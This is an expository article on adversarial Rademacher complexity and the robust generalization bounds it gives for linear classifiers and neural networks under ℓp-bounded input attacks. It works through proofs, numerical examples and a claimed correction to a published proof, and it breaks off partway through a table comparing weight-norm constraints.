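# Adversarial Rademacher complexity: generalization bounds for linear models and neural networks under attack

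## What adversarial Rademacher complexity measures

Adversarial Rademacher complexity is a quantity from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a model that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. An attacker can often make a classifier give the wrong answer by changing an image by a few brightness levels per pixel, too little for a person to notice. The usual defence is adversarial training, which fits the model to these changed inputs, called adversarial examples, instead of the originals. A model trained this way often withstands attack on its training images but fails on new ones. Adversarial Rademacher complexity limits the gap between those two results for every model in a given class at once.

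Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the permitted change to an input that raises the model's loss most, and the outer problem is to choose weights that keep this worst-case loss small. They approximate the inner problem with projected gradient descent (PGD), because nobody has a practical exact method for large neural networks. PGD starts from a random point near the input, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the point back into the permitted region if it has left, and repeats.

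### Loss, risk and the robust generalization gap

A classifier f takes an input x with d coordinates and predicts a label y. A loss measures how bad the prediction is, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of f is its expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution that produced the data, and its training risk is its average loss over the n training examples. The generalization gap is the risk minus the training risk.

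The adversarial loss of f at (x, y) is the largest loss that f suffers on any input x′ within distance ε of x. Distance is the ℓr norm of x′ − x, which is the r-th root of the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, each raised to the power r. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute coordinate, so an ℓ∞ attack of radius 8/255 may change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. The robust risk is the expected adversarial loss on new data, and the robust training risk is the average adversarial loss over the training sample. The robust generalization gap is the robust risk minus the robust training risk.

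This gap can be large. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a residual network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, that reached about 96% accuracy on attacked training images and 47% on attacked test images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern. The network in that paper still classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so most of the failure came from the attack. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, robust test accuracy was around 90% and stayed close to the training figure.

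These percentages slightly overstate robust accuracy, because PGD only approximates the worst case. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 50.0% accurate against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% accurate against 20 steps.

Longer adversarial training can increase the error on attacked test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked a CIFAR-10 model epoch by epoch. Its robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. On ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, the error rose from 62.7% at its best to 85.5%. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the effect is mild at a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and more severe at larger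 radii. Newer training methods have narrowed the gap between robust accuracy in training and on test data, but have not closed it. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, put the remaining gap at about 20 points, with roughly 80% robust accuracy in training and 60% on test data.

### Rademacher complexity, by hand

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match pure noise. Take a sample z₁, …, zₙ and a class H of functions. Flip a fair coin for each point and write σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then look for the function in H whose values agree best with those signs, record how well it agrees, and average over all the coin flips:

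Rad(H) = average over signs of [ max over h in H of (σ₁h(z₁) + … + σₙh(zₙ)) / n ]

For infinite classes, the maximum becomes a supremum, the least upper bound. A class that can match any pattern of signs can also fit chance patterns in the training sample, so a good fit is weak evidence that a predictor will do well on new data. The definition above is the empirical version, which depends only on the given sample. Averaging it over all samples of size n gives the expected version.

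Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the Rademacher complexity of the class of adversarial losses, which contains one function for each model. Xiao and colleagues trace it to two 2018 papers, one by Khim and Loh and the other by Yin and colleagues.

A sample of two points on a line shows what the attack changes. Let x₁ = −1 with label −1, and x₂ = +1 with label +1. Classifier A predicts +1 for every input above −0.8, and classifier B predicts +1 for every input above 0.8. Without an attack, both classifiers label both points correctly, so every loss and every signed sum is 0, and the complexity of this two-model class is 0.

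With an attack radius of 0.5, the attacker can raise x₁ to −0.5, which fools A but not B, and lower x₂ to 0.5, which fools B but not A. The adversarial losses on (x₁, x₂) are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B.

| Signs (σ₁, σ₂) | Sum for A | Sum for B | Larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (+, −) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (−, +) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−, −) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The larger sums average to 1/2, and dividing by n = 2 gives an adversarial Rademacher complexity of 1/4. The two models have the same losses on clean data but different losses under attack. Adding a third classifier with its threshold at 0, which stays correct under both attacks, raises the complexity to 3/8. The maximum for any class with losses in [0, 1] is 1/2, reached when each sign pattern has a model whose loss is 1 wherever the sign is +1 and 0 wherever it is −1.

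The attack does not always increase the complexity. At a radius of 1.9, all three classifiers fail on both points, so their adversarial losses coincide and the complexity drops back to 0. This does not help, because the robust training risk is then 1. Yin and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers the complexity under ℓ∞ attack is never smaller than without it, but their result applies to margins (defined below), not to the losses themselves.

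### The uniform bound

Fix a class F of models before looking at the data, and pick a failure probability δ, say 0.01. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples, every f in F satisfies

robust risk(f) ≤ robust training risk(f) + 2 · Rad(adversarial losses of F) + 3 · √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

Yin and colleagues derive the adversarial version in one step from the classical theorem, which has no attacker. That theorem holds for any class of functions with values in [0, 1]. The adversarial loss is such a function, because the maximum of numbers in [0, 1] is also in [0, 1].

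The factor of 2 comes from comparing the training sample with an imaginary second sample. The proof replaces the unknown risk with the average loss on n fresh examples. Swapping a training example with its fresh partner does not change the probabilities, so the random signs σᵢ can decide which pairs to swap. The signed difference between the two samples then splits into one sum for each sample, and each sum contributes one Rademacher complexity. The last term accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative training sample. Changing a single training example moves the largest gap between risk and training loss in the class by at most 1/n, so that gap is rarely far from its average.

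On CIFAR-10, the complexity term matters much more than the last term. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.022, while the CIFAR-10 network above had a gap of 49 points. If we treat the PGD accuracies as the true worst-case accuracies, any class chosen in advance that contains such a network must have an adversarial Rademacher complexity of at least about 0.23, unless the training sample was among the at most 1% for which the bound fails. The complexity can be at most 0.5, and at that value the bound is vacuous because it exceeds 1, the largest value the risk can take.

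The inequality holds simultaneously for every model in the class, however it was chosen, so it applies to both the best and the final checkpoint of Rice and colleagues. The theorem assumes nothing about the data distribution beyond independent draws. Because the bound is this general, the complexity term has to cover the worst model in the class, even if no sensible training procedure would return it. Yin and colleagues note that Rademacher complexity matches the largest gap in the class up to constant factors. The bound is therefore about right for the class as a whole but may be far too pessimistic for the network that training produced.

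Schmidt and colleagues fixed a distribution and asked how many examples any learning algorithm needs, whereas the uniform bound fixes a model class and holds for every distribution. For two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, in a regime where one example is enough for 1% ordinary error, ℓ∞ robustness at a constant radius requires on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Margins and the contraction lemma

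A loss that counts errors as 0 or 1 is awkward for this theory because a tiny change in a model's output can flip it. The theory therefore uses the margin, the amount by which the model is right. With two labels, −1 and +1, the margin is y·f(x), the label times the output. With more classes, it is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A positive margin means the model's answer is correct.

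The ramp loss is a continuous function of the margin. It is 1 for margins of 0 or less, 0 for margins of γ or more, and falls linearly in between. With γ = 1, a margin of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.7. The ramp loss is never below the 0–1 error, so an upper bound on the expected ramp loss also bounds the error rate. On the training set, the average ramp loss is at most the fraction of examples whose margin is at most γ, which is easy to measure.

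The ramp loss is 1/γ-Lipschitz, meaning that a change of t in the margin changes the loss by at most t/γ. By the contraction lemma, applying an L-Lipschitz function of one variable to every function in a class multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most L. A ramp loss with γ = 0.5 therefore at most doubles the complexity of the margins, and in general a bound on the margins' complexity gives a bound on the loss's complexity.

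Under attack there is one more step, since the adversarial loss is a maximum over a whole ball of inputs. The ramp loss is non-increasing: a larger margin never costs more. The input in the ball that does the most damage is therefore the one with the smallest margin, and

max over x′ of φ( y·f(x′) ) = φ( min over x′ of y·f(x′) )

If the margins inside the ball run from 0.2 to 0.9 and γ = 1, the losses run from 0.8 down to 0.1, and the largest, 0.8, is the ramp loss at 0.2. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, use this identity for attacks in any ℓr norm and any non-increasing loss, which includes the hinge and logistic losses. The smallest margin in the ball is the worst-case margin. Write F̃ for the class of worst-case margins of the models in F. Contraction and the uniform bound together give, with probability at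 least 1 − δ and for every f in F,

P(some allowed change fools f) ≤ share of training examples with worst-case margin at most γ + (2/γ) · Rad(F̃) + 3 · √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

Raising γ shrinks the middle term but increases the first, because more training examples then fall short of the required margin. Much of the literature uses "adversarial Rademacher complexity" for both Rad(F̃) and the complexity of the losses. The complexity of the losses is at most L times Rad(F̃), which is the inequality used in the bounds.

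### Norms

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x the worst-case margin has an exact formula, and it brings in dual norms. Two exponents p and q are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1, so 2 is its own dual and 1 pairs with ∞. An inner product is at most the ℓp norm of one vector times the ℓq norm of the other, and for any vector some partner attains equality. An attacker with an ℓr budget of ε can therefore lower the margin by exactly ε times the norm of w in the dual exponent of r:

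worst-case margin = y·(w·x) − ε·‖w‖, with ‖w‖ in the dual exponent of r

A linear classifier with weights w = (3, −4) has ℓ1 norm 7, ℓ2 norm 5 and ℓ∞ norm 4. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 cuts its margin by 0.7, an ℓ2 attack of the same radius by 0.5, and an ℓ1 attack by 0.4. An example with a clean margin of 1 has zero ramp loss at γ = 1, but its loss rises to 0.7 after the ℓ∞ attack. In d dimensions, the ℓ1 norm can be up to √d times the ℓ2 norm, which is why input dimension enters the bounds for ℓ∞ attacks.

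Neural networks use weight matrices instead of w, and four norms appear repeatedly in the bounds. The examples use the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (0, 5).

| Norm | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | largest singular value: the most the matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length | √45 ≈ 6.7 |
| Frobenius | square root of the sum of squared entries | √50 ≈ 7.1 |
| Group (1, ∞) | ℓ1 norm of each row, then the largest of these | 7 |
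| Group (2, 1) | ℓ2 norm of each row, then their sum | 5 + 5 = 10 |

Conventions for group norms vary. Yin and colleagues group by columns, so they write the row version as the norm of the transposed matrix.

Spectral norms can be used to bound how much an attack changes a network's output. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the standard argument in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. When every activation function is 1-Lipschitz, as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers by 0) is, the product of the layers' spectral norms bounds how fast the output can change. For example, two layers with spectral norms 2 and 3 can turn an ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.1 into an output change of at most 0.6. Such products appear in nearly every bound for deep networks, and they grow quickly with depth.

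### Covering numbers and Dudley's integral

A maximum over infinitely many functions is rarely possible to compute directly. One solution is to replace the class with a finite list of representatives. The distance between two functions is the root mean square of their differences on the n sample points. The covering number N(ζ) is the fewest functions needed so that every function in the class lies within ζ of one of them. For the class of constant functions with values between 0 and 1, N(0.1) = 5, because the constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the class and no four constants can.

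Dudley's integral converts covering numbers at all scales into a bound on Rademacher complexity. In a common form, for every α ≥ 0,

Rad(H) ≤ 4α + (12/√n) · ∫ √( log N(ζ) ) dζ, with ζ running from α to D

where D is the largest root-mean-square size of any function in H. The proof approximates each function first by its nearest neighbour in a coarse cover, then in a finer one, and so on. Each refinement costs the length of the step times the square root of the logarithm of the number of choices. Because only the logarithm counts, even covers with astronomically many members can give useful bounds. The cutoff α lets one stop refining when the finest covers become too expensive.

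The constant functions show how loose Dudley's bound can be. With α = 0 the integral is about 0.54, so the bound is roughly 6.4/√n. The true complexity, which can be computed directly from the average of n coin flips, is close to 0.4/√n for large n. The bound has the right rate in n, but its constant is about sixteen times too large. This is harmless for learning how the gap scales but a serious problem for getting a percentage for a particular network.

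For ordinary losses, the covering argument compares each function with its representative in the cover at the same n inputs. Under attack, each network has its own worst-case inputs, so comparing two networks' adversarial losses means comparing their outputs at different points. Xiao and colleagues identify this mismatch as the main obstacle to extending the covering argument to deep networks.

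## Linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks: where the dimension factor comes from

A linear classifier avoids this mismatch. It predicts the sign of w·x, and the most damaging change to an input depends on the weights and the label but not on the input. Every example therefore loses the same amount of margin, and the complexity of the class under attack has an exact formula. The formula includes a factor that grows with the number of input coordinates (for images, the number of pixels).

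### The worst-case margin, pixel by pixel

The margin y(w·x) is the sum of d terms y·w_j·x_j. An ℓ∞ attack limits the change to each pixel independently, so the attacker can minimize each term separately.

If y·w_j is positive, lowering the pixel lowers the margin, and the best move is x_j − ε. If y·w_j is negative, the best move is x_j + ε. Either way the term falls by exactly ε|w_j|. Adding up the d losses gives the dual-norm formula of the previous section, with the ℓ1 norm as the dual of ℓ∞:

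worst-case margin = y(w·x) − ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

For w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (1, 0.5, −1) and y = +1, the clean margin is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. With ε = 0.1, the attacker moves x to (0.9, 0.6, −1.1), and the margin drops to 0.65. This drop of 0.35 is ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, which is 3.5.

The ℓ1 norm appears because the attacker can change every pixel at once, and the small effects add up. For example, a classifier for 784-pixel images that puts a weight of 1 on a single pixel loses up to 0.1 of margin under an attack of radius 0.1. A classifier that gives every pixel a weight of 1/28 has the same ℓ2 norm but loses up to 2.8 under the same attack.

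### The theorem

Let F be the class of linear classifiers with ‖w‖p ≤ W, and let F̃ be the class of their worst-case margins. Yin and colleagues proved that there is a constant c between 0 and 1, the same for every sample, dimension and attack radius, such that

max{ Rad(F), c·εW·d^(1/q)/√n } ≤ Rad(F̃) ≤ Rad(F) + εW·d^(1/q)/√n

The attack term is εW·d^(1/q)/√n, where q is the dual exponent of p. Its dimension factor d^(1/q) is d for p = ∞, √d for p = 2, and 1 for p = 1.

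The factor is the largest ℓ1 norm that the weight constraint allows, divided by W. In an ℓp ball of radius W, the ℓ1 norm is largest when all d weights have the same size, W/d^(1/p). The norm is then W·d^(1 − 1/p) = W·d^(1/q). *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) rederives the upper bound this way. Since the attack reduces every example's margin by the same ε‖w‖₁, it changes the complexity by at most ε/√n times the largest ℓ1 norm in the class.

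Khim and Loh had independently found a similar upper bound, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. The lower bound was new, and it shows that the dimension factor comes from the class rather than from a loose proof.

### The exact complexity

Inserting the worst-case margin into the definition of Rademacher complexity gives, for one draw of the signs,

max over w of σ₁( y₁(w·x₁) − ε‖w‖₁ ) + … + σₙ( yₙ(w·xₙ) − ε‖w‖₁ )

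Two quantities collect everything that depends on the signs. The vector u = Σσᵢyᵢxᵢ has one coordinate for each pixel, and the number v = ε(σ₁ + … + σₙ) can be positive or negative. The expression becomes

max over w of w·u − v‖w‖₁

The penalty v‖w‖₁ depends only on the sizes of the weights, so the best choice gives each w_j the sign of u_j. We then maximize the sum of |w_j|(|u_j| − v) over the pixels. If v is negative, every factor |u_j| − v is positive, so increasing any |w_j| increases the sum. If v is positive, the best weight is 0 for any pixel with |u_j| below v, since any other weight would reduce the sum.

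Write (t)₊ for the larger of t and 0. The sum is then at most Σ|w_j|(|u_j| − v)₊, and by the duality of the ℓp and ℓq norms its maximum over the ball is W times an ℓq norm:

Rad(F̃) = (W/n) · average over signs of ‖(|u| − v)₊‖_q

The subtraction and the positive part apply to each coordinate. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to (W/n) times the average of ‖u‖_q, which is Rad(F). The labels don't matter in that case, because a uniformly random sign multiplied by a fixed sign is still uniformly random.

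### An error in the published proof

Equation (10) in the appendix of Yin and colleagues gives a slightly different formula, (W/n) times the average of ‖u − v·sgn(u)‖_q, where sgn(u) replaces each coordinate by +1 or −1. In coordinate j, it uses the absolute value of |u_j| − v instead of the positive part. The two agree when |u_j| is at least v. When v is larger, the correct contribution is 0, but equation (10) gives v − |u_j|.

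The error comes from replacing ‖w‖₁ with w·sgn(u) before maximizing over w. The replacement is correct for weights whose signs match those of u, but the maximization also includes weights with the opposite signs. For these weights, when v is positive, the term −v(w·sgn(u)) is positive, whereas the true penalty −v‖w‖₁ is negative.

One example with one pixel shows the difference. Let x = 0.1, y = +1, ε = 1 and W = 1.

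| Sign | u | v | Quantity to maximize over −1 ≤ w ≤ 1 | True maximum | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1w − \|w\| | 0, at w = 0 | 0.9 |
| −1 | −0.1 | −1 | −0.1w + \|w\| | 1.1, at w = −1 | 1.1 |
| Average | | | | 0.55 | 1.0 |

The printed formula is never smaller than the exact one, so the published proof of the upper bound holds. The proof of the lower bound fails because it treats the formula as an equality, and a lower bound on an overestimate need not be a lower bound on the true complexity. The theorem is still correct.

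### Proof of both sides

The repair is to pair each sign vector σ with its negative −σ. Both are equally likely, so the average over all sign vectors equals the average over pairs. Negating the signs turns u into −u and v into −v, and leaves |u| unchanged. Call v the non-negative one of the two values. The two members of the pair then contribute

W·‖(|u| − v)₊‖_q and W·‖|u| + v‖_q

The adversarial complexity is at least the standard complexity. In every coordinate, (|u_j| − v)₊ + (|u_j| + v) is at least 2|u_j|. By the triangle inequality, the two norms add up to at least the norm of the sum, which is at least 2‖u‖_q. The pair's average is therefore at least W‖u‖_q, and averaging over pairs gives Rad(F̃) ≥ Rad(F).

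**Lower bound by the attack term.** Drop the first norm, which cannot be negative. In the second, each of the d coordinates is at least v, and a vector with d entries equal to v has ℓq norm v·d^(1/q). The pair's average is therefore at least W·v·d^(1/q)/2. It remains to average v, which is ε times the absolute value of a sum of n random signs. Khintchine's inequality places the mean of that absolute value between √(n/2) and √n. Dividing by n gives

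Rad(F̃) ≥ εW·d^(1/q) / (2√2·√n)

so the theorem holds with c = 1/(2√2), about 0.35.

By the triangle inequality, each of the two norms is at most ‖u‖_q + v·d^(1/q). The expected absolute value of the sum of the n Rademacher signs is at most √n, so averaging over the signs shows that the adversarial Rademacher complexity is at most Rad(F) + εW·d^(1/q)/√n.

The upper bound can still be tightened. Since (|u_j| − v)₊ is at most |u_j|, the attack adds nothing to the first member of each pair, which halves the attack term. This is the constant 1/2 in Awasthi and colleagues' bound, which covers attacks in any ℓr norm.

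For a pair with |u| = (3, 1), v = 2, W = 1 and p = 2, the two contributions are ‖(1, 0)‖₂ = 1 and ‖(5, 3)‖₂ ≈ 5.83, which average to about 3.42. The standard complexity corresponds to ‖u‖₂ ≈ 3.16, and the halved attack term to 2·√2/2 ≈ 1.41. The average is larger than each of these and smaller than their sum, 4.58, as the theorem requires.

Awasthi and colleagues prove their lower bound by flipping signs in w·u − v‖w‖₁. They never solve for the best w, so they avoid the faulty step. With their constants, the upper bound is at most 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times the lower bound.

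### Why an ℓ1 constraint removes the factor

For p = 1 the dual exponent is ∞, so the dimension factor is d^(1/∞) = 1. An ℓ∞ attack can reduce the margin by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. An ℓ1 constraint caps that norm at W, so the attack reduces the margin by at most εW, however the classifier divides its weight among the pixels. Under an ℓ2 constraint, the classifier can spread its weight evenly over all d pixels and reach an ℓ1 norm of √d·W.

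MNIST has 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Let the attack radius be 0.1, let W = 1, and use the constant 1/2. The attack term is then

- for p = 2: 0.1 × 28 / (2 × 244.9) ≈ 0.0057
- for p = 1: 0.1 / (2 × 244.9) ≈ 0.0002

The ratio is √784 = 28. This comparison overstates the benefit of the ℓ1 constraint, because the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 fills only a small part of the ℓ2 ball of radius 1. To include the evenly spread classifier with weights 1/28, the ℓ1 radius has to be 28, and the attack term is then 0.0057 again. The ℓ1 constraint helps when some classifier with a small ℓ1 norm fits the data well, such as one that relies on a few informative pixels, but not when every good classifier needs most of the image.

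The standard term also depends on dimension, though more weakly. For p = 1, Awasthi and colleagues bound Rad(F) by W·√(2 log(2d))/n times the largest norm of any single pixel's values across the sample. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this bound is at most W·√(2 log(2d))/√n. With the MNIST numbers, that is about 0.016, far more than the attack term of 0.0002. But quadrupling the number of pixels raises √(2 log(2d)) only from 3.8 to 4.2.

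Yin and colleagues tested the advice on MNIST. They trained linear classifiers for the ten digits on random samples of only 1,000 images, to make the gap easy to see, and added a penalty λ‖W‖₁ on the weight matrix W. They computed the worst-case inputs exactly, without PGD, which is possible because the classifiers are linear. In their plot, raising λ from 0 to 0.001 and then to 0.002 lowers the robust generalization gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy under attack) at attack radii up to 0.03. A penalty can also shrink this gap by lowering training accuracy, so the result supports the claim about the gap but does not establish that ℓ1 regularization improves robust accuracy on new images.

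### More than two classes

With K classes, the classifier has a weight vector w_k for each class k and gives that class the score w_k·x. The difference between the scores of the correct class y and another class k is (w_y − w_k)·x. This is again linear in x, so the attack can lower it by up to ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁.

If every w_k has ℓp norm at most W, the theorem of Yin and colleagues for this case contains an attack contribution of

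(2/γ) · εW·K^(3/2)·d^(1/q)/√n

where γ is the margin of the ramp loss. In the two-class bound with the same unhalved constant, the contribution is (2/γ)·εW·d^(1/q)/√n. Ten classes multiply it by 10^(3/2), or about 32. For p = 2 and the MNIST numbers, it rises from about 0.023/γ to 0.72/γ. At γ = 1, the attack alone would use up most of the range between 0 and 1.

This result is an upper bound with no matching lower bound, so the factor K^(3/2) may come from the proof technique. The factor d^(1/q) appears for the same reason as with two classes.

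### When the factor matters

A factor of √d is large for images with thousands of pixels, but whether it matters depends on how the standard term changes as d grows.

For p = 2, the standard complexity is at most W·B/√n, where B is the root mean square of the images' ℓ2 norms, and it is at least 1/√2 of that. The halved attack term is εW√d/(2√n). Dividing the second by the first gives a ratio of about

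ε√d / (2B)

The numerator is an ℓ2 length, since moving each of d pixels by ε changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of ε√d. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, accordingly treat B + ε√d as the size of the adversarial examples. The attack term matters when the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is large compared with the image's.

If the root mean square pixel value s stays fixed, then B = s√d, the two factors of √d cancel, and the ratio is ε/(2s) at every resolution. If B stays fixed instead, the ratio grows like √d. The table uses ε = 0.1, W = 1 and n = 60,000, with s = 0.3 in the first case and B = 8.4 in the second, so the two cases coincide at d = 784.

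| d | Attack term | Standard term, pixel size fixed | Ratio | Standard term, ℓ2 norm fixed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | 0.0029 | 0.017 | 0.17 | 0.034 | 0.08 |
| 784 | 0.0057 | 0.034 | 0.17 | 0.034 | 0.17 |
| 3,136 | 0.0114 | 0.069 | 0.17 | 0.034 | 0.33 |

Higher-resolution photographs belong to the first case, because pixel values stay on the same scale as the number of pixels grows. The second case arises when preprocessing rescales each input to a fixed norm, or when the extra coordinates are mostly zero. For example, adding a black border to an image leaves its norm unchanged but gives the attacker more pixels to perturb.

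Yin and colleagues tested the dimension factor in the second case. They built two more versions of MNIST, with 196 and 3,136 pixels per image, and kept the ℓ2 norm of every image the same. For the larger version, they replaced each pixel of value a with a 2 × 2 patch of pixels of value a/2. For the smaller one, they replaced each 2 × 2 patch with a single pixel whose value was the square root of the sum of the four squared values. With no regularization and 1,000 training images, the robust generalization gap of linear classifiers grew with d.

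Each pixel of value a becomes four copies of value a/2 in the enlarged images. Any linear classifier on the original images can be adapted to them by giving each copy half of the original weight w. The margins on clean images stay the same, since 4 × (w/2) × (a/2) = wa, and so does the ℓ2 norm of the weights, but the ℓ1 norm doubles. An attack of radius 0.01 on the enlarged images therefore reduces the margin as much as an attack of radius 0.02 on the originals. If the copies had kept the full value a, a quarter of the weight on each would have given the same margins without changing the ℓ1 norm or the effect of the attack. The experiment confirms the theorem, but the effect comes from keeping ε fixed while the pixels get dimmer.

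Chu tested the same three input dimensions with convolutional networks, trained on 1,000 MNIST images against one-step gradient attacks. The gap was larger at 196 pixels than at 3,136. This does not contradict Yin and colleagues, because the linear theorem does not cover such networks and a 196-pixel image has lost detail that a classifier could have used. But it is a reason not to predict the gap from the input dimension alone.

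### From margins to losses

The theorem concerns the complexity of worst-case margins. The attack lowers every example's margin by the same penalty, ε‖w‖₁, so the penalty cancels when one compares the average worst-case margin on the training set with its expected value on new data. For raw margins, the attack therefore adds nothing to this gap. It does add to the Rademacher complexity, because n random signs rarely sum to exactly zero and so correlate slightly with a constant. Rademacher complexity therefore matches the largest gap only up to a term of order 1/√n that scales with the largest mean in the class, which here includes the penalty.

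Chu makes the related point that an attack on a linear model merely shifts the whole class. He proposes a different measure, based on how much the loss can rise as an input moves away from a training example. The attack does not increase this measure for linear classifiers. But his generalization bound shrinks with the sample size like n^(−1/d), much more slowly than 1/√n. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, n^(−1/d) is still about 0.99.

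Classification needs a loss such as the ramp loss, which is not linear, and there the penalty no longer cancels. The ramp loss also limits the damage, because it never exceeds 1. Let p = 2 and let every training image have ℓ2 norm at most R. No clean margin can then exceed WR. If the penalty ε‖w‖₁ is larger than WR, the classifier fails on every example and all its losses are 1. Replacing the penalty by WR leaves those losses at 1, so the penalty can be cut off at WR without changing any loss on the sample. The contraction lemma and the argument for the upper bound then give

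Rad(adversarial ramp losses) ≤ (1/γ) · ( Rad(F) + min(εW√d, WR)/(2√n) )

The attack term for the losses stops growing once ε√d reaches R. With R = 8.4 and ε = 0.1, that happens at about 7,000 pixels. Beyond that point, the dimension factor still raises the complexity of the margins but not this bound on the losses. Yin and colleagues' lower bound therefore does not carry over from margins to losses.

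This fits an earlier result by Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not increase under attack. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Yin and colleagues object that this result doesn't explain why robust generalization is difficult, and that norm-based bounds are often tighter than VC bounds. Both points are fair, but for linear classifiers the norm-based bound on the losses also has a ceiling. When W√d is large enough to reach it, the classifier with evenly spread weights already has a robust training risk of 1.

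## Matching the weight norm to the attack norm

An ℓ1 constraint removes the dimension factor under ℓ∞ attacks because these attacks lower the margin by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. An attack measured in another norm lowers the margin by ε times a different norm of the weights, so a different constraint suits it. Awasthi and colleagues worked out the attack term for every combination of attack norm and weight norm.

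### The theorem for any pair of norms

Let the attacker have an ℓr budget of ε, and let r* be the dual exponent of r, so that 1/r + 1/r* = 1. As before, F is the class of linear classifiers with ‖w‖p ≤ W, and F̃ is the class of their worst-case margins. Write

A = max( 1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p) )

for the dimension factor. Then

max{ Rad(F), εWA/(2√2·√n) } ≤ Rad(F̃) ≤ Rad(F) + εWA/(2√n)

The attack terms on the two sides differ only by a factor of √2. For r = ∞, the exponent is 1 − 1/p = 1/q, so the factor is d^(1/q), as in the previous section.

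The product εA is the largest ℓq length of any permitted perturbation, where q is the dual exponent of the weight norm. For ℓ2-bounded weights and 784 pixels, an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 therefore gives the same attack term as an ℓ2 attack of radius 2.8.

The table gives A for the three common attack norms. Its last row shows how the bound on the standard term Rad(F) grows with d when the typical size of the pixel values stays fixed.

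| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 attack | 1 | 1 | √d |
| ℓ∞ attack | 1 | √d | d |
| No attack, pixel size fixed | √(log d) | √d | d |

The dimension factor is absent exactly when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1, that is, when p ≤ r*. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend a regularizer with p between 1 and r*. The ℓ2 penalty (weight decay) meets this condition for an ℓ2 attack, but only the ℓ1 penalty meets it for an ℓ∞ attack.

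The theorem also implies that the extra loss of margin on the enlarged MNIST images from the previous section is specific to the ℓ∞ attack. An ℓ2 attack of fixed radius would reduce an adapted classifier's margin by the same amount at both image sizes, because the classifier's ℓ2 norm does not change.

### Proof

An ℓr attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖r*. The first step is to find how large this norm can be when ‖w‖p ≤ W.

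If p ≤ r*, the ℓr* norm is at most the ℓp norm, and therefore at most W. A classifier that uses a single pixel can reach W. If p > r*, Hölder's inequality shows that the ℓr* norm is largest when all d weights equal W/d^(1/p), as with the ℓ1 norm. The maximum is then W·d^(1/r* − 1/p), where 1/r* − 1/p = 1 − 1/r − 1/p. In both cases the maximum is WA.

With u and v as in the previous section, we maximize w·u − v‖w‖ over w. The maximum is at most the maximum of w·u plus the maximum of −v‖w‖. The second maximum is 0 when v is positive and |v|WA when v is negative, so its average is WA/2 times the mean of |v|. That mean is at most ε√n, and dividing by n gives the upper bound.

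The lower bound uses two symmetries. Flipping all the random signs negates both u and v, as in the previous section. Replacing w with −w reverses w·u but leaves the norm alone. The following four expressions therefore have the same average maximum:

w·u − v‖w‖, w·u + v‖w‖, −w·u − v‖w‖, −w·u + v‖w‖

Averaging the first two cancels the penalty and leaves w·u. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so the average maximum is at least that of w·u, which gives Rad(F). Averaging the second and fourth cancels w·u and leaves the average maximum of v‖w‖, which is again half the mean of |v| times WA. Khintchine's inequality bounds this from below as before.

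### The cost of a norm that is too small

Every p from 1 to r* avoids the dimension factor, but these norms are not equally good. The radius W must be large enough to include a classifier that fits the data, and how large that is depends on p.

Suppose a good classifier w for 784-pixel images puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 pixels. Its ℓ1 norm is 10, its ℓ2 norm is 1 and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.1. For each p, let W be just large enough to include w. The table lists the terms of the upper bound, multiplied by √n, for pixels with a root mean square value of 0.3.

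| Weight norm | W needed | Standard term | ℓ∞ attack, radius 0.1 | ℓ2 attack, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 10 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| p = 2 | 1 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
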